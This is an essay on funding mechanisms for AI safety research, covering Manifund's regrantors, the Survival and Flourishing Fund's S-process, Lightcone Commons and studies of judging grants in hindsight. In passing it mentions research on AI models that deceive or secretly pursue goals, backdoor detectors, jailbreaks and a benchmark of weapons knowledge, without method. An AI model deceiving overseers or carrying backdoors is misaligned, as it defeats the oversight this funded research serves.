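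Most of what Manifund's regrantors support, such as papers, software and conference travel, looks fairly harmless. But a legality check would not catch a project that might speed up dangerous AI development. Manifund publishes the proposals, which gives outsiders a chance to object, and it paused two of its first 160 or so grants because of such objections.

Regrantors can also err by waiting for each other to fund a project. Austin Chen, who helped set up Manifund, recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Everyone thought the projects were obviously good, but it was unclear which regrantor should pay for them.

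### Where the money has gone

By mid-2026, the regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400, and the total was about 3% of what Coefficient gave Resolution.

The 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and distributed about $2.0 million in 146 grants. Half of the grants were for about $6,500 or less. The number of grants varied widely between regrantors. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, spread about $215,000 over 38 grants, while Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Joel Becker together allocated about $800,000, or 40% of the total.

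Despite all the small grants, most of the money went to a few projects.

| Project | Amount | Regrantors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies how society should handle superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 | Established organisation |
| Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 | New group |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and an events venue | $135,000 | 4 | Established organisation |
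| Apart Research, which trains new researchers | $115,000 | 4 | Established organisation |
| A feature film about people gradually losing control to AI | $100,000 | 2 | New project |
| AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers | $97,000 | 4 | Established organisation |
| Research on acausal interactions | $80,000 | 3 | Unfashionable theory |
| The Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | New project |

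These eight projects received 32 of the 146 grants and $1.11 million, or 56% of the money. The other 114 grants totalled about $870,000. Of the $1.11 million, about $712,000 went to established organisations, $320,000 to new groups and projects, and $80,000 to theory, though sorting the projects by type takes some judgement.

The theory concerns AI systems that might influence each other without contact, because each reasons about what the other would do. Thomas Larsen, who gave half of the $80,000, wrote that he had asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only good things. So his decision rested partly on the opinions of a few specialists, as a foundation's might have.

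Across the whole cycle, clearly theoretical projects received roughly $145,000, or 7%. The largest grant after the acausal work was $40,000, also from Larsen, for "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Counting $25,000 for PIBBSS, which supports basic research, would bring the share to about 9%. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor explains another $25,000 grant to the organisation. The regrantor thought some of its "blue sky" research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if easier approaches to alignment failed. This is a good reason to make a speculative grant, but it accounts for a small part of the money.

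For the 2025 cycle, Manifund wanted grants that were local, small and fast. It expected larger funders to know about any organisation that had already raised more than $1 million. Many of the small grants fit that description well, including $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo, $10,000 for a musical about AI safety and a few thousand dollars each for student research projects. Longview, by contrast, rarely considered grants of less than $200,000 at the time. The biggest grants fit less well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone, though he acknowledged that he had meant to support individuals studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals.

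The regrantors had reasons for these grants. Two of Lightcone's four backers wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. Nanda asked Forethought to apply, and Perez credited Forethought's work with opening up research directions that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. These opinions are informed, but other funders could easily have found the same organisations. Perhaps the established groups were the best use of the money, or perhaps busy experts come across fewer unknown projects than they should in theory. Nobody has compared the regrants with what a central fund would have chosen.

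### Four early bets

Some of the grants from 2023 and early 2024 are now old enough to judge roughly by their results. The strongest example may be one of the smallest grants, the $7,200 that Joel Becker gave in October 2023 to Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had ideas for experiments and good contacts at AI companies, but he was unsure whether to ask a company for a desk and access to its models. Becker paid for five weeks of his time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a commissioned assessment of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might have welfare that matters. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He might have achieved the same without it, but he had not asked for funding, so no other funder was considering him.

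Austin Chen gave Neuronpedia $2,500 in July 2023, the first money it had raised. Its creator, Johnny Lin, was then making a game about AI safety. The game became a set of tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Chen could hardly have predicted what Neuronpedia would become, because Lin had not thought of it yet, so the small grant was a bet on Lin that paid off. In the same month, Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher. Bloom later collaborated with Neuronpedia and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

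Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, directed a much larger grant in January 2024, giving $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, including biological and chemical weapons and hacking. The resulting WMDP benchmark is now a standard test for researchers who try to remove such knowledge from AI models. Hendrycks was well placed to know what the field needed, though a benchmark is easier to judge than theoretical work.

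The fourth bet is Timaeus, and Manifund has made the largest claims for it.

### Did $143,000 turn into $7.6 million?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the early backers of Timaeus would have earned if it had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including Manifund's $143,000. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant and divides:

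(0.2 × $160 million) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

By this estimate, the $143,000 is now worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund gives as its total regranting budget to date.

The calculation wrongly treats a grant as a valuation. Investors who value a start-up are pricing a share of its future profits, but Coefficient got no such share. The $160 million is what Resolution may cost, not a measure of what it has achieved. If Resolution spends all the money and learns nothing, the calculation will still give 53. The grant does show that a large funder, after an investigation, thought highly of the combined team. That is useful evidence, but it is a forecast made before most of the work.

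Even if Timaeus is treated as a start-up, Manifund's calculation leaves out dilution. Start-ups issue new shares when they raise money, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but does not reduce its own stake to account for those sales. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% each time, the early backers would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake. Their return would fall from 53-fold to about 27-fold, and the $7.6 million would fall to about $3.9 million, which is too little to cover the $5.2 million.

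The 20% credit is also a guess. Manifund notes that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but it chose a lower figure because Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, may deserve much of the credit. The return before dilution would be about 13 times at 5% credit and about 133 times at 50%.

Manifund's comparison fails because of how it values Timaeus, not because it picks a winner after the fact. A funder who expects most of the value to come from a few hits can reasonably compare the best hit with the cost of all its grants, including the failures, and Manifund does this. Still, Manifund says that Timaeus could be the best safety grant of 2023 by this measure, so nobody should expect the next regrant to do half as well.

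Timaeus might have been funded without Manifund. It had already applied to SFF, which granted it about $455,000 later that autumn. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have received its other funding regardless. The regrantors clearly provided money sooner, and Hoogland says this let his team start months earlier. He is also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support played a significant role in getting the later grants.

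If there was an 80% chance that Timaeus would have reached the same point without Manifund, the grant can be credited with a fifth of the $3.9 million raised. That is about $780,000, more than five times what the regrantors spent. On these assumptions the grant was still very good, as long as money raised is an acceptable stand-in for value. But $780,000 is far less than the cost of the rest of the programme.

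The research itself would be a better measure. Richardson, who describes his views as low-confidence, thinks that Timaeus's central idea about abrupt changes during training has held up and that the approach was worth pursuing. Timaeus has published numerous papers on it. It is much harder to tell whether the papers have made any AI system safer, and Manifund's calculation does not address that.

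### Top-ups and disappointments

In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four projects, hoping to extend its funding from six months to about a year. It received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that it never built its planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), although other researchers completed a similar project with a related method. Timaeus also did not do the planned work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A project on evaluating models contributed to a paper with other funding, and the fourth project led to a position paper and some continuing research. Timaeus blames the funding shortfall and changing priorities for how the projects turned out. It published the update more than a year after the funded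 work had stopped.

This is a fairly normal outcome for research, and $80,680 could not have paid for everything. But the public proposal and reasons are of little use if nobody checks afterwards. In its review of 2023, Manifund acknowledged that regrantors and recipients had little contact once a grant was made.

Richardson also identifies three grants that he considers poor fits for regranting, which funders rarely do publicly. In one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a benchmark. The details were confidential, so outsiders could not judge the work, and Epoch already had money from larger funders. Richardson also worried that the benchmark might help companies train more capable AI. Of the grants on record, this one is closest to the harmful project in the arithmetic above, although he stresses that people disagree about whether such work is harmful at all.

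Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a new publication at the organisation he directs. Richardson thought the publication was promising but argued that a donor who wanted to support it could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed this, pointing out that the publication had existed for only a couple of weeks, while his grant for WMDP, which had similar features, had had more time to prove itself.

The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that the organisation was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave defended the grant, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the EU and that it could not take money from Open Philanthropy. The second point is a good reason for a regrantor to fund it, and I would not count the grant as a failure based on Richardson's evidence.

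 Chen noticed that all three were large grants by a single, very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had money.

In 2024 Nanda and Kidd made a smaller grant of $9,000 to Gavin Leech for an updated survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy saw the proposal through a forum post and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey appeared that December and seemed about as thorough as the previous edition, but it received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong. Leech did not produce the polished version for policymakers that the larger budget was meant to cover, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson would make the grant again, while Nanda was less sure that it had been particularly good.

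The 2023 programme also had practical problems. D's five regrantors had impressive credentials but little time, and $400,000 was not enough to make them rearrange their work. They initiated five grants and supported 15, while the eleven people with small budgets initiated 11 and supported 41. Hubinger was the exception among the five, with nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget. Until the last weeks of the year, much of the large pot looked likely to go unspent. Then three regrantors recommended so many grants at once that Manifund ran out of money and had to refuse two it would normally have approved. Manifund admits that the best projects are unlikely to have all appeared in December. At a September review, before this rush, D had judged the grants somewhat better than expected.

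### Regrantors with their own money

For 2026, Manifund hopes to raise at least $2 million, which would give ten to fifteen regrantors $100,000 each to start with. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to fifteen people with a track record and $50,000 each to twenty others. Manifund (2026) has published a list of people it would like to recruit, including Hoogland, Long and Bloom, so people who did well with early grants may soon make grants themselves.

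The list also includes several employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Manifund wants to try having such employees pay for part of their own budgets, now that some have a lot of money to give. It has also invited anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to become a self-funded regrantor. These donors choose the projects, and Manifund handles the agreements and transfers. This helps donors whose money is in a donor-advised fund, because most such funds pay only registered charities, and many people who need small grants don't work for one.

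Self-funded regrantors can also make loans and investments. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has arranged a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch and a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp. Any repayment normally returns to the regrantor's account, where it can fund another project. Self-funded regrantors also bear their own losses, whereas D had to trust Hubinger's judgement and would have borne the loss if he was wrong. However, no outside donor can cut a self-funded regrantor's budget the year after a bad choice.

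Leo Gao's microgrants are the most direct attempt to fund speculative ideas. Gao offers $10,000 at a time, mainly for alignment research, and asks for "unusual ambitious ideas" that others might hesitate to support. Each grant is small, so little money is lost if he chooses badly. He launched the programme the same day he asked Manifund for help with the logistics. By July 2026 he had made ten grants, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*.

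Another new scheme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million that month in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It is meant for small projects that existing funders overlook. Its first three reviewers were Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors, so Kidd could easily review an applicant on one site whom he had already turned down on the other.

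## Pooled evaluators: the S-process and Lightcone Commons

A donor who uses regrantors has to choose them before seeing what they will fund. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) S-process, short for "simulation process", several evaluators score the same applications, and the donor sees what each would fund before deciding how much money to assign to each evaluator. SFF has run grant rounds this way since 2019, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a similar system to other donors.

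### How the S-process divides the money

Each evaluator tells the software how much good the first dollar given to a project would do and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more. Someone who needs one year's salary might make excellent use of $100,000 and have little use for a second $100,000. The funder rates each evaluator in the same way, stating how much the first dollar given on that evaluator's advice is worth and how quickly that value falls. These ratings determine how much money each evaluator can allocate.

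The evaluators then take turns. At each turn, the software moves a small sum ($1,000 in a 2021 round) from one evaluator's budget to the project where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the project already has. After the first results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has the evaluators vote on which projects to discuss. The evaluators can change their numbers until the end of the last meeting, and the funder can still adjust the final amounts.

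Suppose Ana and Ben evaluate three projects, and a donor gives each evaluator $100,000 to allocate. To keep the example short, the money moves in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much good each evaluator expects from a dollar. Neither thinks any project could use more than $100,000.

| Project | Ana, first $50,000 | Ana, second $50,000 | Ben, first $50,000 | Ben, second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
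| New theory | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Training course | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Ana first funds the theory, which she rates at 10, and Ben funds the benchmark, which he rates at 8. On her second turn, Ana funds the theory again because she now rates it at 7, still above the course at 6. Ben then funds the course. The theory ends up with $100,000, even though Ben thinks it is worthless, and the other two projects get $50,000 each.

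A committee that averaged the scores would have given the theory nothing. The theory's first $50,000 averages 5, while every step for the benchmark and the course averages at least 5.5, so those two would have received the whole $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to avoid this outcome. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that all of them like.

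Ana can do this only because the donor trusts her. If the donor gave her $50,000 and Ben $150,000, the theory would get $50,000, and if the donor had not picked her, it would get nothing.

Ben cannot vote against the theory. If he thought it would do serious harm, he could try to persuade Ana or the donor, but during the turn-taking his strongest objection would count the same as indifference. The S-process is therefore also open to the unilateralist's curse, although its discussions and the donor's final say give the others a chance to stop a bad grant.

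The curves also give applicants a reason to ask for a lot of money. In 2021 the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar a project could use. If funding stops when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, a team that could use $100,000 gets $50,000, while an equally good team that convinces the evaluators it could use $1 million gets $500,000. Evaluators who noticed this problem could bend the curve to correct for it.

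### Who backed what in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lets readers see how often evaluators backed different projects. Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. SFF also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. For each of the 88 grants, the announcement shows how much came from each track and how much from the average.

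Thirty-three of the grants received money from only one track, and 57 received nothing from the averaged evaluator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI risk organisations, was awarded $1.6 million, 97% of it on the recommendation of the Freedom Track. PIBBSS, the basic research group that Manifund's regrantors also support, got 99% of its $1 million from the same track. The averaged evaluator gave nothing to either. These look like real examples of Ana's theory, but a zero does not prove that anyone disliked a project. Evaluators may have passed over a good project because others had already funded it, and the averaged evaluator controlled only about a tenth of the money.

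Most of the money for both organisations also came with a condition. SFF made $994,000 of the PIBBSS award a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the scoring. A project that only a few people believe in therefore has to persuade more people before it can collect the matching money.

Abstract theory needed less protection from consensus than one might expect. Seven grants, worth $1.67 million in total, went to work on the foundations of how intelligent agents reason, including $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. The averaged evaluator contributed to all seven but gave nothing to MATS or the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also gave nothing to some more exploratory groups, such as Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. However, the consensus depended on who the evaluators were, and Tallinn had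 chosen several who take this kind of theory seriously.

### Speculation grants

A round takes months, so SFF also lets individuals approve faster payments, called speculation grants. The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists about 40 "speculators" with about $20 million between them. A typical budget is $400,000 and the average is about $500,000. One speculator can approve a grant within a week of the application, but speculators have no deadline for deciding.

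A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If a project has received Y dollars and the round recommends Z, SFF recommends a further

max(0, Z − Y)

so the project never has to return money if the round's evaluators like it less than the speculator did. In 2025, seven of the 88 grantees had already received more than the round recommended, by a total of $590,000. The largest gap was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 before the evaluators settled on $85,000.

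The next round also determines how much the speculator can give away in future. SFF's own example is Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute. The round's evaluators compare those dollars with the best dollar in the round and judge that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 of the best dollars. Tallinn decides how generously to refill the budgets, and in this example he triples the figure. Alice's new budget is

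$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

If the evaluators had valued her grant at only $10,000, she would have had $180,000 left. When Alice is also an evaluator in the round, SFF leaves out her scores.

This gives speculators feedback within months, which is rare in research funding, but the feedback measures whether another panel agrees with them rather than what the research achieves. A speculator who funds a strange idea that takes five years to show results may lose budget for it in the first year. However, SFF allows speculators to ignore the next panel's tastes, and they never own the money, so they risk only influence and some reputation.

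Speculators also act as gatekeepers, because only applications with a speculation grant are guaranteed a place in the round. Evaluators can let in others, but Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. An outsider usually has to convince one of about 40 speculators and then at least one of a dozen evaluators. That is easier than winning over a majority of a committee, as long as somebody in each group is open to the idea.

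### The 2026 round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main round for 2026, the first with two funders. The round's recommendations totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Most of the excess came from the Freedom Track, where recommendations were nearly eight times the top of that track's estimate.

| Recommended by | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
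|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M–$4M | $1.80M | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Averaged evaluator | No estimate | $3.58M | No estimate | $10.40M |

The Freedom Track's $31.22 million mainly reflects how much money the funders placed behind that track's evaluators, not how much the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spent on freedom, because evaluators could fund projects from any track. In 2025 the track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. Twelve evaluators took part in the pool. SFF planned for six on the Main Track, which leaves three for each of the others. On those numbers, the three Freedom Track evaluators directed nearly half of the money, an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million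 for each Main Track evaluator.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has often spent more than it forecast. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, it distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023 after estimating $10 million, and $19.86 million in 2024 after estimating at most $15 million. The extra money helps the projects SFF funds, but a low forecast may deter a team that needs $2 million from applying to a track expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million in total. It may also leave twelve part-time evaluators with much more work than they prepared for.

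Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. Three weeks before publication, Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC had also declined to handle some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Few donors would object to the first rule, but the second requires a judgement about tone and likely reactions, and could exclude a blunt campaign that an evaluator considers the best use of the money.

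SFC responded to these problems by adding an Advisory Organizations Panel of nine outside organisations, which gives its opinion on grants that might do both good and harm. SFC has named four of them: the Center for AI Safety, the university research centre CHAI, the research group FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of the four had received SFF grants in 2025. SFC asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative answer on each, or abstain. SFC says the panel cannot approve or veto anything, and that SFC's earlier messages wrongly suggested it could.

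Asking outsiders about possible harm is a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, because objectors have no vote in the turn-taking. It also gives established organisations a say over projects that may criticise or compete with them. SFC has not published the opinions or said how many grants they changed, so nobody outside SFC can tell whether the panel mostly stopped dangerous work or embarrassing work.

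The funders can also change the outcome after a round ends. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation to the theorist John Wentworth because of public statements it said were contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design speculation grants, runs Lightcone Commons through his organisation Lightcone Infrastructure. It keeps the central idea of the S-process but drops many of SFF's rules. There are no separate tracks, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings, so they can stick to subjects they know. Each evaluator ranks projects and states how much to fund each one before moving to the next. Donors can rank projects in the same way, rank evaluators to follow, or combine the two.

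When several funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one funder is giving $6 million and another $2 million, the first pays $300,000 of a $400,000 grant and the second pays $100,000. If the larger funder wants the project to have only $200,000, it pays $150,000 of that amount and the smaller funder pays $50,000, plus the remaining $200,000 alone.

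The rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for others to fund a popular project so that they can spend their own money on something else. Manifund's regrantors ran into this problem when they each hoped somebody else would pay for Timaeus. But the rule works only if funders admit which projects they want. If the larger funder leaves the shared project off its list, the smaller one pays the full $400,000, and the larger one saves $300,000 while the project still gets funded. Lightcone makes this harder to do unnoticed, because funders can see most evaluations and each of them must approve the final allocation. If one funder changes its list, the others can change theirs. A funder that commits and then fails to pay within two months cannot take part again.

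Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On a $45 million round, the evaluators' share would be at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each for the fifteen people on Lightcone's list on 1 November. Large funders pay less, so the real figure is probably lower. Paying evaluators is better than asking busy experts to volunteer, as Manifund did in 2023, but the fee is the same whether the grants turn out well or badly. Evaluators earn more by attracting more money, which favours people donors already know, and they earn nothing by advising a donor to wait.

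Lightcone handles urgent requests through direct grantors. A funder gives them budgets to make grants immediately, without anyone else's agreement. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $30,000, the grantor's budget gets $10,000 back and the project receives another $20,000. If the round awards nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder refills it. A grantor who wants to keep making grants therefore has to predict what the next set of evaluators will like, just as an SFF speculator does.

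Lightcone planned to run a round every three months but now aims for one a month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027 and to cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. Researchers between jobs would benefit most. But each round would compare fewer projects, so funders would have to guess more often whether a better one will turn up next month.

The first round attracted about $45 million, compared with Lightcone's forecast of $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone has decided the grants, which include $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. The Corrigibility Research Fund is moving its applications to the platform, and the organisation Ought is sponsoring a themed fund whose applicants also enter the main round.

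### Does pooling protect minority judgments?

The second SFF round of 2021 distributed $9.6 million. One of its evaluators recalled that nobody on the panel would have spent the whole sum alone, because each saw too few good projects. Together they found uses for almost all of it. A committee that required agreement would have funded only the projects where their choices overlapped.

The same evaluator thought the process still favoured familiar causes, well-connected applicants and plans that were easy to explain. The evaluators had little time and mostly knew the same people, so a vague doubt about an applicant's competence could keep an application from being funded. The algorithm preserves the influence of an evaluator who disagrees with the others, but it cannot help a project that all of them overlook for the same reason.

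That problem may get worse as the platforms become more closely connected. Five of Lightcone's 15 evaluators are also among the 18 speculators SFF has named, so an applicant turned down by one system may meet some of the same people in the other. Lightcone also shows each evaluator's ranking to the others by default, which helps them catch mistakes but also tempts them to copy a respected colleague. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants that funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see their applications, except for any sensitive details the applicants hold back. An application and any damaging comment about it can therefore reach many donors.

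SFF's caution in 2026 came mostly from outside the algorithm. SFC declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended and consulted the advisory panel about others. The averaged evaluator's share of the money also rose, from 10% in 2025 to 16% in 2026, though most of the money stayed with individuals. Lightcone, by contrast, gives nobody the power to block another funder's grant, although its own charity can refuse to process one. This better protects unusual projects from being blocked, but it protects dangerous projects just as much.

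SFF could use its 2025 grant records to test whether the S-process works as intended. That year it made 30 grants that had support from only one track and no money from the averaged evaluator, and 31 that the averaged evaluator did help fund. If the first group produces more failures but also more of the best work, the S-process is working as SFF designed it. Nobody has published that comparison, which would require agreement on which of the 61 projects had done the best work.

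## How well can the value of research be judged?

Funders and evaluators often disagree about which projects did the best work, even after the work is finished. This is a particular problem for retroactive funding, which relies on hindsight being much more accurate than foresight. Few people have tested either kind of judgement on AI safety grants. The results so far suggest that hindsight helps a lot in judging what a project produced but much less in judging its value.

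### Predicting what a grant will do

Open Philanthropy's staff could attach forecasts to the grants they recommended, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew the grant. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports how 743 of these forecasts, drawn from all the organisation's causes, turned out. He uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The staff got 0.217.

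The staff's forecasts had only 13% less error than those of a forecaster who knows nothing, although the staff usually spent seconds or minutes on each one. Their probabilities were mostly about right. Of the 41 events to which they gave an 80% to 90% chance, 34 happened. They were worse at predicting which events would happen, and 59% of their forecasts lay between 30% and 70%. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, which may have made the results look better than they were.

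Most of Prieto's examples are forecasts of milestones, such as hiring staff or starting a trial. One comes closer to the value of the work, but it is still a forecast of someone's opinion, giving a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work "very good" after two years.

In 2022 Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools for better decision-making, ran a regranting programme with money from the FTX Future Fund. Two reviewers scored each of more than 630 applications, and further rounds left 37 finalists, 28 of which agreed to share their plans publicly. In *USD13,000 of prizes for changing our minds about who to fund*, Clearer Thinking invited outsiders to forecast its opinion of those 28 by betting on Manifold Markets. The twenty most profitable traders would share $10,000. The other $3,000 would fund $250 awards for the arguments and information that most changed the reviewers'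 minds.

The traders had to predict which projects would get money, not which would succeed. A trader who thought a project was brilliant but expected the reviewers to dislike it had reason to bet against it. Such a market can show how predictable a funder's taste is, but a funder who follows the odds will mostly make the choices it would have made anyway. The $250 awards had a better chance of improving decisions because they paid for facts the reviewers lacked, though the reviewers also judged which facts mattered. A market on the results of research would avoid this circularity, but it would take years to settle and would still need someone to judge the results.

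### Six judges and nine old grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) comes closest to directly testing how well research can be judged in hindsight. Four years after Open Philanthropy made nine grants worth about $4 million, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to estimate each grant's ex post counterfactual value relative to the others.

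The researchers first used two methods to value the grants. In one, they compared the grants in pairs, and software turned the comparisons into a value for each grant. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each with a reference grant from its group, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They gave their answers as ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

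A person who uses both methods on the same grant should get similar ranges. Five researchers did this for nine grants each, and in 19 of the 45 cases the two ranges did not overlap. One researcher's ranges overlapped for eight grants, and another's for only three. Part of the mismatch may be because the program that combined the comparisons worked poorly for grants that might have done harm. Even so, Sempere was very surprised by how often people contradicted themselves.

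About a month later the group discussed the grants for an hour, and everyone made a final estimate. These estimates mostly overlapped, but that shows little agreement, because the ranges could be very wide. On a scale where the nine grants together were worth roughly 100, one researcher put a grant for Oxford research on the global politics of AI between 48 and 90. Another put it between −16 and 54, allowing that it might have done harm. A third gave a range from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any estimate.

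The researchers agreed more about how value was distributed across the grants. Many attributed most of it to a single grant and thought several others had been close to worthless. This is consistent with heavy-tailed returns, but it only shows that the researchers believed returns were heavy-tailed.

Sempere considers the agreement after the discussion a weak sign of accuracy. The researchers may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He had also chosen friends and colleagues and given them a briefing that contained some of his own opinions. Judges from rival schools of research would probably have agreed less. Nobody asked these six people for estimates in 2018, so there is no way to tell how much four years of hindsight improved their answers.

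The exercise took only 20 to 40 hours of work in total. Sempere estimated that between one person working half-time and two working full-time could assess several hundred grants a year this way. For important decisions, he recommended slower methods that spell out how a grant is supposed to have an effect.

### Looking up what became of the grantees

A simpler approach is to check whether grantees did what they had promised. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried this with 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the money went out. He worked alone and relied mostly on brief internet searches.

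| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If the six projects with unknown outcomes had all done so too, the figure would be 74%. Those six also received more money than any other group, over a third of the total spending.

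When Sempere followed up on some grantees with no visible results, he found work that was unpublished or just hard to find, though he had first suspected that such grantees had failed. A retroactive funder who relied on a quick search would therefore underpay researchers who don't publicise their work. Sempere also noticed that people did significantly better if they had experience of the kind of work they proposed. He suggested a model in which people first work for free to show what they can do, although this would be hard on anyone without savings.

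The table's categories also rate results against expectations, so they show how surprising the results were, not how valuable. With heavy-tailed returns, one of the six pleasant surprises could be worth more than everything else in the table, or all six could be minor.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Views are easy to count, but it is harder to know whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher, or how many of them he would have made without the grant, since he also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon.

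### An argument about failed ambition

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that had not worked, or not yet. He thought jobs and funding were biased against such research. He had planned to list examples, but was uncomfortable choosing them without doing more analysis than he thought was worthwhile.

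Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he would have preferred Braun to praise only the ambitious work that had been a good idea given what was known at the time. He gave the example of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of how neural networks behave that could be used to detect misaligned AI. He thought mechanistic interpretability, an especially detailed kind of interpretability research, had been "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because talented people could have done something more useful and because the ambitious mood around the subject had made the research itself worse.

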